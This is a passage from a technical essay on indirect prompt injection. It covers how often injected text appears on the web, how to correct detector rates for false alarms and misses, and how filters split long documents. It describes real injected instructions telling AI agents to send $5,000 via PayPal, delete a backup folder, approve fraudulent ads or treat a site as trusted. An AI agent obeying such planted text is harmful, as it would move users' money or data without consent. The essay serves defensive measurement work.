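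These percentages don't give the share of all web injections that would succeed. The sample contained each instruction once, so an instruction found on one page counted as much as one found on a thousand. The models also had no tools. They could follow an instruction to switch to German, for example, but the trials can't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

### Whether there are more of them

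Google repeated its search on several monthly versions of the archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, which allowed it to track changes over time. Its staff first looked for well-known phrases, then used Gemini, Google's own model, to classify the intent of each passage and judge whether it fit the page's subject. People then reviewed the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of detections in the malicious category rose by 32%.

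The post doesn't give the number of detections in either month. In the combined data of Khodayari and colleagues, 13 instances were attempts to steal data and 157 were attempts to make the system run harmful commands, which are roughly the two types that Google labels malicious. If Google's malicious category also contained 170 instances in November, a 32% rise would mean 54 more. A single site could add that many by putting one sentence in its page template.

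Changes in the archive's size could also have contributed to the rise. At the same rate, a version with 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more injections than one with 2 billion. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The rise may well be real, but without the counts it is weak evidence that attackers have become more active.

Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which keeps past versions of websites, for older copies of the pages that had an injection in October 2025. Of the pages with an available copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and about 65% a year earlier, so many injections last a long time. These figures don't show that injections became more common, because the sample left out pages whose injections had been removed before October. Removals are also common. When the team revisited the pages in January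 2026, 34% of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone.

Comparing searches by different teams is even less reliable. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a newer Signals Corps study of 217 million server responses from a 2026 version of Common Crawl. Signals Corps found nearly 8,000 sites that send headers addressed to AI systems. That is 28 times the 285 hosts found in October 2025, even though Signals Corps searched less than a fifth as many pages. But it counted any header addressed to an AI system, and only some of these headers were attempts to manipulate one. The broader definition could account for most of the difference.

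### How serious the attacks are

The injections Google found were mostly unsophisticated. They included a hidden request to change the assistant's tone, attempts to promote a business, and a link that leads AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The attempts at theft and destruction mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

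Security companies have documented more threatening cases. Researchers at Forcepoint, which sells data security products, searched live websites for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". Sewani describes ten cases they verified in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One page contains instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder.

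Sewani's post documents only the pages and doesn't identify an agent that obeyed their instructions, although he writes that every case ends with a real-world action. The intent behind some of the instructions is also uncertain. He classifies one as an attempt to steal an API key, but the same text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden answer, so whoever wrote it may have wanted to stop contestants from solving a puzzle with AI.

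Unit 42 used its own telemetry and describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing an instruction. In the most elaborate case, the page for a fraudulent "military glasses" advert contains 24 injected instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed review system. The most common intents in its data were producing irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 gives no total, so these percentages can't be converted into page counts.

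The collections also overlap. The site with the $5,000 request appears in both companies' reports. Another of Forcepoint's ten cases is an instruction for the AI to send visitors to a particular website, and it ends with "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same request and ending 1,262 times across 359 pages on one host. If that host is the same site, one case in Forcepoint's list makes up about 8% of the 15,387 instances in the academic study.

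The researchers disagree about what similar wording in injected instructions means. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's and Forcepoint's work and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint nevertheless took similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Website owners could also have copied a well-known sentence from one another, which would explain the popularity of requests for random numbers at least as well.

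The investigation of "Summarize with AI" links that Check Point Research cites provides firmer evidence of shared tools. Microsoft (2026) found its 50 prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Each link contains a ready-made prompt, which the assistant receives as soon as the user clicks. All 31 companies were genuine businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package that adds the buttons to a website.

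The phrase search would probably have missed these prompts, since "remember this site as a trusted source" doesn't cancel any earlier instruction. Detectors have a different problem, because the text arrives in the user's own message and looks as if the user typed it. The 50 is a count of wordings, so it doesn't show how many emails carried the links or how many people clicked them.

More recent reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. Google's finding that injections were unsophisticated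 describes the web up to February and may already be out of date.

### Injected pages and agents' traffic

The rate of 8 pages per million measures how common injected text is on the web. A company that runs agents needs to know its exposure, the share of its agents' reads that include an injection. The two rates would be equal if agents chose pages at random from the archive, but people send agents to particular sites for particular tasks.

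Suppose a company's agents read a million web pages in a month. The numbers below are invented, apart from the rate of 8 per million:

| Pages that the agents read | Reads with an injection |
|---|---|
| A million pages chosen at random from the archive | 8 |
| 950,000 on popular sites with 1 injection per million pages, and 50,000 on obscure sites with 20 per million | 2 |
| 990,000 chosen at random, and 10,000 repeat visits to one supplier's page that has an injection | 10,008 |

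Exposure is 0.0002% in the middle row and about 1% in the bottom row, even though both rows could describe the same web. The bottom row shows the effect of repetition, since the supplier's page appears 10,000 times in the traffic log but only once in the archive. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should meet injections less often than the average across all sites. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even some of the popular ones, which matters for agents that screen applicants or compare prices.

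An agent may also fetch a page without passing the injection to its model. Half of the instances in the combined data are in headers, which are left out by tools that give the model only the page's text. The count of injected pages is therefore too high for an agent with such a tool, but too low for an agent that a site recognises and targets with a separate version of the page.

Much of what agents read isn't on the public web. The supplier's document reached the buyer as a private file, so no crawler will record it. Agents also read emails, calendar entries and descriptions of the tools they can use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers it had already flagged. For all these reasons, both figures can be correct even though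 Check Point's rate of almost 1% is more than a thousand times the rate on the web.

To measure exposure, researchers would have to start with the pages and files that agents opened. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that protect browser agents, comes closer to this than a web archive, because it dates each injection by when a live product detected it. Calculating a rate from such detections would also require counting the clean pages that the same agents read.

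## From a detection rate to the true share

To estimate how many injections reach its agents, a company usually starts with a detector's count, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed injections. If the company knows the detector's true positive rate and false positive rate, it can correct for both errors with simple algebra. Check Point publishes neither rate, so its figure of almost 1% is compatible with very different amounts of hostile traffic.

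### Solving for prevalence

Let r be the detection rate and p the prevalence. Injected inputs make up a share p of the traffic, and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them. Harmless inputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and the detector flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives:

r = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives:

p = (r − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the invented month of 10,000 documents, the detector flagged 1.89%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the formula gives 0.89 ÷ 89, or 1%, which matches the prevalence in that example.

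Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive results on a medical test is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

The table applies the formula to a detection rate of 1%, close to Check Point's figure for long payloads in May. The error rates are hypothetical. Precision is p × TPR ÷ r.

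| Detector | TPR | FPR | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.5% | 0.63% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

With Detector A, half of the flagged inputs are false alarms, so the true share is well below the published 1%. Detector B rarely raises a false alarm but misses half of the injections, so the true share is almost twice the published one. With Detector C, false alarms on harmless traffic alone account for the whole 1%, and the estimated true share would be the same whether the TPR was 50% or 99%.

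If the FPR were 1.5%, the formula would return a negative prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that an impossible result means the observed rate could not have come from a test with those error rates. A detector with an FPR of 1.5% would flag about 1.5% of the traffic even if nobody attacked. Chance can produce a slightly negative result in a small sample, but a negative result in a large sample probably means the error rates were measured on different material.

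### Why false alarms matter so much when attacks are rare

Security researchers met this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are hostile. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its TPR to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising its FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share to about 2%, even if it still catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms at that point.

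The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. In Axelsson's example, harmless records outnumber hostile ones by 50,000 to one, so a tiny false-alarm rate produces more alarms than all the intrusions do.

Detectors for AI agents have the same weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scores a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs contain attacks and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raises 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs contained attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

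Because prompt injections are rare, the estimated prevalence is also very sensitive to the FPR. For Detector A, lowering the assumed TPR from 80% to 70% raises the estimate from 0.63% to 0.72%. Lowering the assumed FPR from 0.5% to 0.4% instead raises it from 0.63% to 0.75%.

An FPR that small is hard to measure. If a vendor tests Detector A on 1,000 harmless inputs and it flags five, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR is 0.16% to 1.16%. The estimated prevalence is just over 1% if the FPR is at the lower end of that interval, and below zero if it is at the upper end. With 100,000 harmless inputs and 500 false alarms, the range of estimates narrows to 0.57% to 0.68%, assuming the TPR is exactly 80%.

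The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues take from the original paper shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose that n is the number of inputs in the traffic, and that the vendor measured the TPR on m₁ injected inputs and the FPR on m₀ harmless ones:

variance of p ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

When p is 0.63%, the multiplier is 0.00004 on the TPR term and 0.99 on the FPR term, so uncertainty about the TPR hardly matters, while uncertainty about the FPR counts almost in full.

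Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the effect. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The study that supplied the test's false-positive rate included only 32 women without HIV, and by the formula, that group accounts for about four-fifths of the variance.

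### An audit that would supply the missing numbers

A vendor can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by having people label a random sample of its own traffic. Injections are rare, so a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless prompts. Sampling the flagged and unflagged inputs separately is more efficient.

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million prompts in a month. The vendor randomly draws 1,000 of the flagged prompts and 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones, and gives them to reviewers who can't see which ones the detector flagged. The reviewers find 500 injections among the flagged prompts and none among the unflagged ones.

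The estimate weights each reviewed prompt by the number of prompts it represents. A flagged prompt in the sample represents 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 prompts, and an unflagged one represents 990,000 ÷ 5,000 = 198. The sample contained 500 injections among the flagged prompts and none among the unflagged ones, so the estimate is 500 × 10 + 0 × 198 = 5,000 injections, or 0.5% of the traffic.

The zero doesn't show that the detector missed nothing. If a share q of the unflagged prompts carried an injection, the chance of drawing 5,000 clean ones would be (1 − q)^5,000. That chance falls to 5% when:

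q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.06%

At 95% confidence, up to 0.06% of the unflagged prompts, or about 590, could still carry an injection. The flagged group also has sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 4,690 to 5,310 injections. Adding the two ranges puts the total between roughly 4,700 and 5,900, or 0.47% to 0.59% of the traffic. The confidence in this combined range is at least 90%, because each of the two ranges has a 5% chance of missing the true value.

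Here the possible misses change the total by about an eighth. They would matter far more if the detector flagged few prompts. If it had flagged only 1,000, half of them correctly, the same clean sample would still be consistent with about 600 missed injections on top of the 500 it caught, and the true total could be more than double the known one. Reducing the limit to 0.006% would take 50,000 clean prompts.

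An audit of this size would easily tell the three invented detectors apart:

| Detector | Expected injections in 1,000 flagged prompts | Expected injections in 5,000 unflagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 503 | 6 |
| B | 902 | 46 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

So a few weeks of reading could settle whether a published 1% means 0%, 0.6% or 1.8%.

Pinterest runs a similar audit every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gives items a higher chance of selection if many people saw them or a safety model scored them as high risk. It then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so the risk score affects the estimate's precision without biasing it. In production, using the score raised the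 share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A security vendor could use its detector's score in the same way and sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed injections are probably most common.

Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-scoring items can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive weighting filled a fifth of the sample with violations but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. A few low-scoring items had almost no chance of selection, so each one selected represented an enormous number of others.

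Leaving out the weights causes a different error. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports major errors in 6.9% of a sample that deliberately included many risky passages. Weighting the sample to represent the full collection lowered the estimate to 2.9%. Reading only the riskiest fifth of the collection would have found about 40% of the major errors. A vendor that checks only its highest-scoring unflagged prompts should likewise expect to miss many injections.

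### Reviewers who disagree

The calculation assumes the reviewers' labels are correct, but people can disagree about what counts as malicious. Hard cases include an employee's role-play script, a job advert with an instruction for bots to identify themselves, and a product page with an instruction for assistants to recommend the product. A written rule has to settle these cases before the audit begins, because it determines what the prevalence measures. If 200 of the 500 injections in the flagged sample were employees' own attempts to get round the assistant's rules, counting only instructions planted by outsiders would lower the estimated prevalence from 0.5% to 0.3%, a difference larger than the sampling error.

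Reviewers make mistakes even with a fixed rule. Pinterest compared reviews by trained staff with labels agreed by its policy specialists. Taking the majority of three reviews instead of relying on one lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, and raised the share of violations found by about three points in both. These figures concern images and posts, so they don't give an error rate for reviewers of prompts, but they suggest that one review per input isn't enough.

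Mistakes in the unflagged sample distort the estimate especially strongly. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless prompt in 1,000 as an injection, they will add about five to the sample of 5,000. With a weight of 198, those five count as 990 injections and raise the estimate from 0.5% to 0.6%. A second and third reviewer should therefore check every injection that the first one reports in that group. This adds little work because there are few of them.

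The Rogan-Gladen estimator can also correct the reviewers' own errors if someone measures those errors on cases of similar difficulty. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of vibration alarms in industrial machinery, reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of the hardest harmless cases. The study assumed a rate of 5% to 10% for clear harmless cases and corrected each group separately. For prompts, a security handbook full of quoted attacks would belong in a different group from an invoice.

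### Language models as labellers

Reading 6,000 prompts is slow, especially if some are as long as the supplier's 8,000-token document. Many teams now have a language model do this kind of labelling from written instructions. At Pinterest, this made the work about 15 times faster and cut its cost by more than 90%.

A model that labels inputs is another detector, so the same equation applies to it. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90% would give an estimate almost twice the true figure. Pinterest therefore writes the labeller's instructions mainly to keep false positives low. It also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the labeller's FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

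A model can match human reviewers' total while mislabelling many individual items, so comparing totals isn't enough. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that a model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as the human reviewers. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but the two errors cancelled out. If only 1% of the tweets were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 24% of them as hateful.

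*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such a labeller's errors using a smaller set of examples that people have also labelled. Its confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from both sets. The paper simulates a labeller with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, using 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw labels almost never contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected ones did.

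Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the human labels between the two classes. For a labeller with Detector A's error rates that flags 1% of inputs, their approximation gives about 16 harmless examples for each injected one. With a typical test set, split evenly between attacks and harmless prompts, reviewers would spend far too much of their time on the attacks.

Researchers can reduce the human work further by choosing which items people check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of misinformation in a set of headlines with 616 human labels, while the best competing method needed 742. But the target was an interval ten percentage points wide, which would be useless for a prevalence near 1%. Misinformation also made up 55% of that set, so the savings may differ for rare events.

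A model that labels documents for prompt injection has to read the injected text, which may instruct it to report that the document is harmless. It may also miss the same injections as the detector. If neither recognises an instruction written in ordinary business language, a sample of unflagged documents will look clean however large it is, so people need to read part of that sample too.

### When the correction fails

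Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased when attacks are more or less common in live traffic than in the test set, as long as the labeller's error rate for each kind of input, injected or harmless, is the same in both. Several other methods lack this property. For example, multiplying a new detection rate by a precision measured earlier gives a wrong estimate if attacks have since become more or less common.

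The remaining condition, that TPR and FPR stay the same, often fails. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found that one detector caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, with the threshold set for a 1% FPR on each. Suppose this detector had an FPR of 1% in live traffic and flagged 1.1% of inputs. The first TPR would imply a prevalence of 0.11%, and the second would imply 9.1%. The choice of TPR has an unusually large effect here because the formula divides by TPR minus FPR, which is very small when the TPR is 2.1%.

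Benchmark TPRs are also likely to be higher than TPRs on live traffic. Liu used attacks that were not adapted to the detectors and calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds. Using a TPR that is too high makes the estimated prevalence too low.

The FPR depends on which harmless inputs the detector receives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with almost perfect scores on its own test data flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. They chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the result is not an estimate of the FPR on office traffic. But a customer whose staff write about security all day could have a much higher FPR than a furniture seller, and a single average FPR would be wrong for both.

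Comparing groups is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's TPR exceeded its FPR by 38 percentage points for one model's answers but by only 9 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same error rates, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

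Errors can follow a pattern even when average accuracy looks good. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that when language models labelled online conversations, their errors produced a false link between addressing someone as "you" and escalation. Checking agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for measured error rates did not remove it. Length could cause a similar problem in prompt traffic if the detector or the labeller makes more mistakes on long documents.

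Check Point's chart compares short and long payloads, so correcting it requires a separate TPR and FPR for each line. The safest way to obtain them is to audit short and long prompts separately, using the same months, customers and threshold as the chart.

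## How a filter reads an input longer than its window

Short and long prompts need separate error rates partly because a detector often can't read a long prompt in one go. Most detectors that screen an assistant's inputs are small models with short context windows. Of the fifteen that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested in *LongPIBench*, ten read 512 tokens at a time, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048. The models they protect often accept 100,000 tokens or more, and ordinary work uses much of that space. *LongPIBench* includes realistic tests built from papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

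A 512-token window covers 6.4% of the supplier's 8,000-token document, and a 2,048-token window covers about a quarter. The 40-token instruction is near token 4,000, so a window of either size that starts at the beginning of the document misses it. Whoever installs the detector has to decide how it should handle the rest of the document.

### Truncating, segmenting and rejecting

The option that takes the least computation is truncation, in which the detector reads the beginning of the document and the software discards the rest. Scanning then takes the same amount of computation however long the document is. But the result looks the same as one for the whole document. In the buyer's case, the detector would read the letterhead and the first specifications and report nothing wrong. Liu ran each detector as its documentation describes, which meant truncating long inputs for eleven of the fifteen.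 Two general-purpose language models used as judges in the same study were given at most 6,000 characters of any tool output, or about 1,500 tokens, although both can read far more.

Segmentation cuts the document into pieces that fit the window. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends this for Prompt Guard 2, a free detector that comes in two sizes, both with a 512-token window. Meta supplies code for splitting long inputs, but the developer has to add it. The detector scores each segment, and the software takes the highest score as the document's score. Taking the average would hide most injections, because one segment with a score of 1 and fifteen with a score of 0 average 0.06. The detector reads the whole document this way, but the supplier's document now needs sixteen scans instead of one, and each scan can raise a false alarm.

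A detector with a longer window needs fewer segments. With a 2,048-token window, the supplier's document fits in four. Each scan takes more computation, however, because a typical detector compares every token with every other token in the window. Making the window four times as long multiplies the number of comparisons by sixteen per scan and by four for the whole document. The instruction also makes up a smaller share of a full window, 2% instead of 8%, which may make it harder to detect.

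The software can also reject any input that exceeds the limit. This is safe, but it stops a company's staff from summarising an ordinary contract, so the company may give in to pressure from them and let long documents through unscanned.

A filter can miss an injection even when it scans the whole input. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and dropped a label for embedded instructions because it was too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 could therefore miss the instruction in the supplier's document, which asks for a mailbox search and an email.

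### What the main products document

Cloud services state their limits in different units. Google Cloud counts about four characters to a token, so the supplier's document has roughly 32,000 characters. The table applies each documented limit to that document and to a 100,000-token document, which is about the length of a book.

| Product | Documented limit | 8,000-token document | 100,000-token document |
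|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens per window | 16 segments | 196 segments |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters per request | 4 requests | 40 requests |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens for injection detection | 1 request | Over the limit |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 200,000 characters a second for content filters | 0.16 seconds of the quota | 2 seconds of the quota |

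For Prompt Shields, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* allows 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for up to five documents combined, so an assistant that retrieves five passages has an average of 2,000 characters for each. That page dates from the product's preview, but TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* gives the same limit per request and warns that longer prompts fail unless the software splits them. Microsoft's early documentation, *Prompt Shields*, also says that an input over the limit returns an error. Other products split long inputs automatically. The AISIX gateway never truncates text to fit and checks every piece in its own call, according to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. Two companies that both use Prompt Shields may therefore differ greatly in how much of a long document they check.

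Google Cloud's Model Armor reports a match if it finds one. If it finds none, it reports no match when the text is within its limit and a skipped check when the text is over the limit. An application that blocks only on a match will treat a skipped check like no match and let through a document that Model Armor didn't fully check. Google Cloud doesn't charge for skipped data, so the skipped text won't appear on the bill either.

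Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 MB, however little text they contain. If the supplier's document included product photographs, it could exceed this limit with only 8,000 tokens of text. No token limit applies when an application sends text in real-time streaming mode.

The token limit has changed over time. Google Cloud's older *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection and said that accuracy fell beyond that point without producing an error. Another version of the quota page gives 10,000. The supplier's document was four times the oldest limit, and the customer would have received no warning. When a vendor raises its limit, its filter may start to detect injections in long documents that it previously missed, so its detection rate for long inputs could rise without any new attacks.

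AWS mainly limits how fast customers can send text, measured in units of 1,000 characters. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs in Amazon Bedrock* gives a default quota of 25 units a second. Its sample code cuts text longer than 25 units into pieces of 12, which would split the supplier's document into three. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports a higher quota of 200 units a second for content filters, which include the check for prompt attacks. The quota covers all of a customer's traffic, so the check on a long document can fail because of other requests sent at the same time.

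Web application firewalls, which screen requests to websites for older attacks such as SQL injection, have a comparable limit. They usually inspect the body of a request only up to a set number of kilobytes, and the operator chooses whether to allow or block larger requests. With a 16 KB limit, for example, a firewall would inspect about half of the supplier's document if the request contained nothing else. But a request to an AI model often also contains the system prompt and the earlier conversation, which may reach the limit before the document begins. A company that relies on such a firewall to protect its assistant needs to compare the limit with the size of complete requests.

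### How false alarms add up

Suppose that the detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments and that its errors are independent. A harmless segment passes with probability 1 − f, so all n segments of a harmless document pass with probability (1 − f)^n. If the software flags a document when any segment is flagged, the document's FPR is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The supplier's document of 8,000 tokens has 16 segments (8,000 ÷ 512 = 15.6, rounded up). If f is 0.1%, the FPR for harmless documents of that length is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. For harmless documents of 100,000 tokens, which have 196 segments, the FPR is about 18%.

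To keep the document's FPR at a chosen level F, the formula has to run in reverse:

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

The last column below gives the segment FPR that would keep the document's FPR at 0.1%.

| Document length in tokens | Segments | Document FPR if f = 0.1% | Document FPR if f = 1% | f needed for a document FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1 in 4,000 |
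| 8,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 15% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 32,000 | 63 | 6.1% | 47% | 1 in 63,000 |
| 100,000 | 196 | 18% | 86% | 1 in 196,000 |

Detectors are often compared at an FPR of 1%. That setting is of little use for long documents because, as the fourth column shows, the filter would flag 86% of harmless books and soon be switched off. It would also flag at least 86% of books that contain an injection, even if it couldn't distinguish injections from harmless text. A high TPR on long documents therefore means little without the FPR on harmless documents of the same length.

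The same arithmetic could affect Check Point's chart. A segment FPR of about 0.06% would flag 1% of harmless 8,000-token documents but only 0.06% of harmless prompts that fit in one segment. If Check Point's detector works this way, the number of segments could explain part of the gap between its lines for short and long payloads. The rise between March and May would still need another explanation, such as longer documents.

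### What a stricter threshold costs

Lowering f means raising the threshold, so the filter misses more injections. In Liu's results on simulated office and banking tasks, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections at its default threshold, where it also flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs, but only 2.1% at a 1% FPR. The detection rate of one of the general-purpose models used as judges fell much less, from 77.5% at a 6.7% FPR to 57.4% at 1%.

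A detector can reliably rank attacks above harmless text and still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. In Meta's own test on English prompts, the first version of Prompt Guard scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. At a 1% false positive rate, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the newer one caught 97.5%. Almost all of this gap comes from the small share of harmless prompts with very high scores.

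Neither Meta nor Liu reports a TPR at 1 in 16,000, which is 160 times stricter than 1%. A simple model gives an idea of what might happen. Suppose that the scores of harmless and injected segments follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the detector catches 90% of injected segments at a 1% FPR:

| Segment FPR | Injected segments caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 70% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 41% |
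| 1 in 196,000 | 21% |

In this model, the detector that catches nine in ten injections at the usual test setting would catch about four in ten if its operator allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 documents like the supplier's. Real scores don't follow neat curves, so the actual loss could be smaller or much larger. Liu reports that PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the maximum. No usable threshold would let that message through and still catch attacks.

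The strict settings are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 16,000, a tester would need about 48,000 harmless segments with no false alarms, and for 1 in 196,000, almost 590,000. The test set behind PIGuard's 2.1% rate contained 585 harmless tool outputs, so one false alarm makes the rate 0.17%. A company could collect enough segments from its own traffic within days, but it would have to make sure they were harmless.

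### When errors are not independent

Segments of the same document share an author, a subject and a format, so a detector that wrongly flags one segment is more likely to wrongly flag others. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer documents. In the extreme case, the detector wrongly flags either every segment of a document or none, and the false positive rate per document equals the rate per segment, 0.1%.

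Dependence between segments' errors can't make a document's FPR much higher than the formula gives. The chance that at least one of n segments raises a false alarm is never more than n × f. That limit is 1.6% for the supplier's document and 19.6% for the 196-segment one, both close to the figures for independent errors. For documents of 8,000 tokens, the true rate lies between 0.1% and 1.6%, as long as the average segment FPR is 0.1% for documents of that length. An operator who sets f at 0.1% ÷ n keeps the document's FPR at or below 0.1% however the errors depend on each other, although the threshold may be stricter than necessary.

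A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap between the limits is. Suppose one document in 100 is a security handbook, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the segments in handbooks but never flags any other harmless text. The average segment FPR is still 0.1%. With 16 segments per document, 81% of handbooks contain a false alarm, which is 0.8% of all documents. With 196 segments, nearly every handbook contains one, so the document FPR is about 1%, compared with 18% if errors were independent.

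A defender can look for such clustering by comparing the measured FPR on whole documents with the rate the formula predicts. If the measured rate is much lower, a few types of document are causing most of the false alarms, and fixing the filter's errors on those types will help more than raising the threshold for all documents.

### Instructions that cross a boundary

Software that cuts a document every 512 tokens may split an instruction in two. A 40-token instruction at a random position is split about 8% of the time (39 of 512 possible starting points), and a 200-token instruction 39% of the time. The detector then scores two fragments, neither of which may look like an instruction, while the assistant reads the whole instruction. AWS warns developers that critical text could span two or more pieces, and recommends dividing text by meaning instead of by a fixed number of characters.

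Overlapping segments solve this for short instructions. Sheltron, one of the detectors that Liu tested, reads 1,024 tokens at a time, and each window starts 768 tokens after the previous one. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. For a document of length L, a window of w tokens and a step of s tokens, the number of windows is:

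n = 1 + (L − w) ÷ s, rounded up

Sheltron needs 11 windows for the supplier's document, compared with 8 without overlap. A detector with a 512-token window and an overlap of 64 tokens would need 18 instead of 16. That overlap adds little computation and ensures that the 40-token instruction appears whole in at least one window. The extra windows add some false alarms, but fewer than the same number of independent segments would, because the detector has already read most of their text.

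Splitting a long input into overlapping segments ensures that the detector reads every word. But the overlap can't help when the meaning of a passage depends on text many pages away, as a contract clause may depend on a definition at the beginning. The detector has to read both passages together to judge them. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service checks each prompt and response separately and doesn't use the conversation history, so the same limit applies between messages.

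A defender can test coverage by inserting a sentence that the detector reliably flags on its own into harmless documents of several lengths. The sentence should appear at the beginning, middle and end, and across the points where the software cuts the text. If the detector misses it everywhere after a certain point, the software is probably truncating the text or exceeding a limit. If the detector misses it only at the cuts, the overlap between pieces is missing or too short. Logging how many tokens the assistant received and how many the detector scanned would also reveal the first problem in live traffic.

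### Time and money

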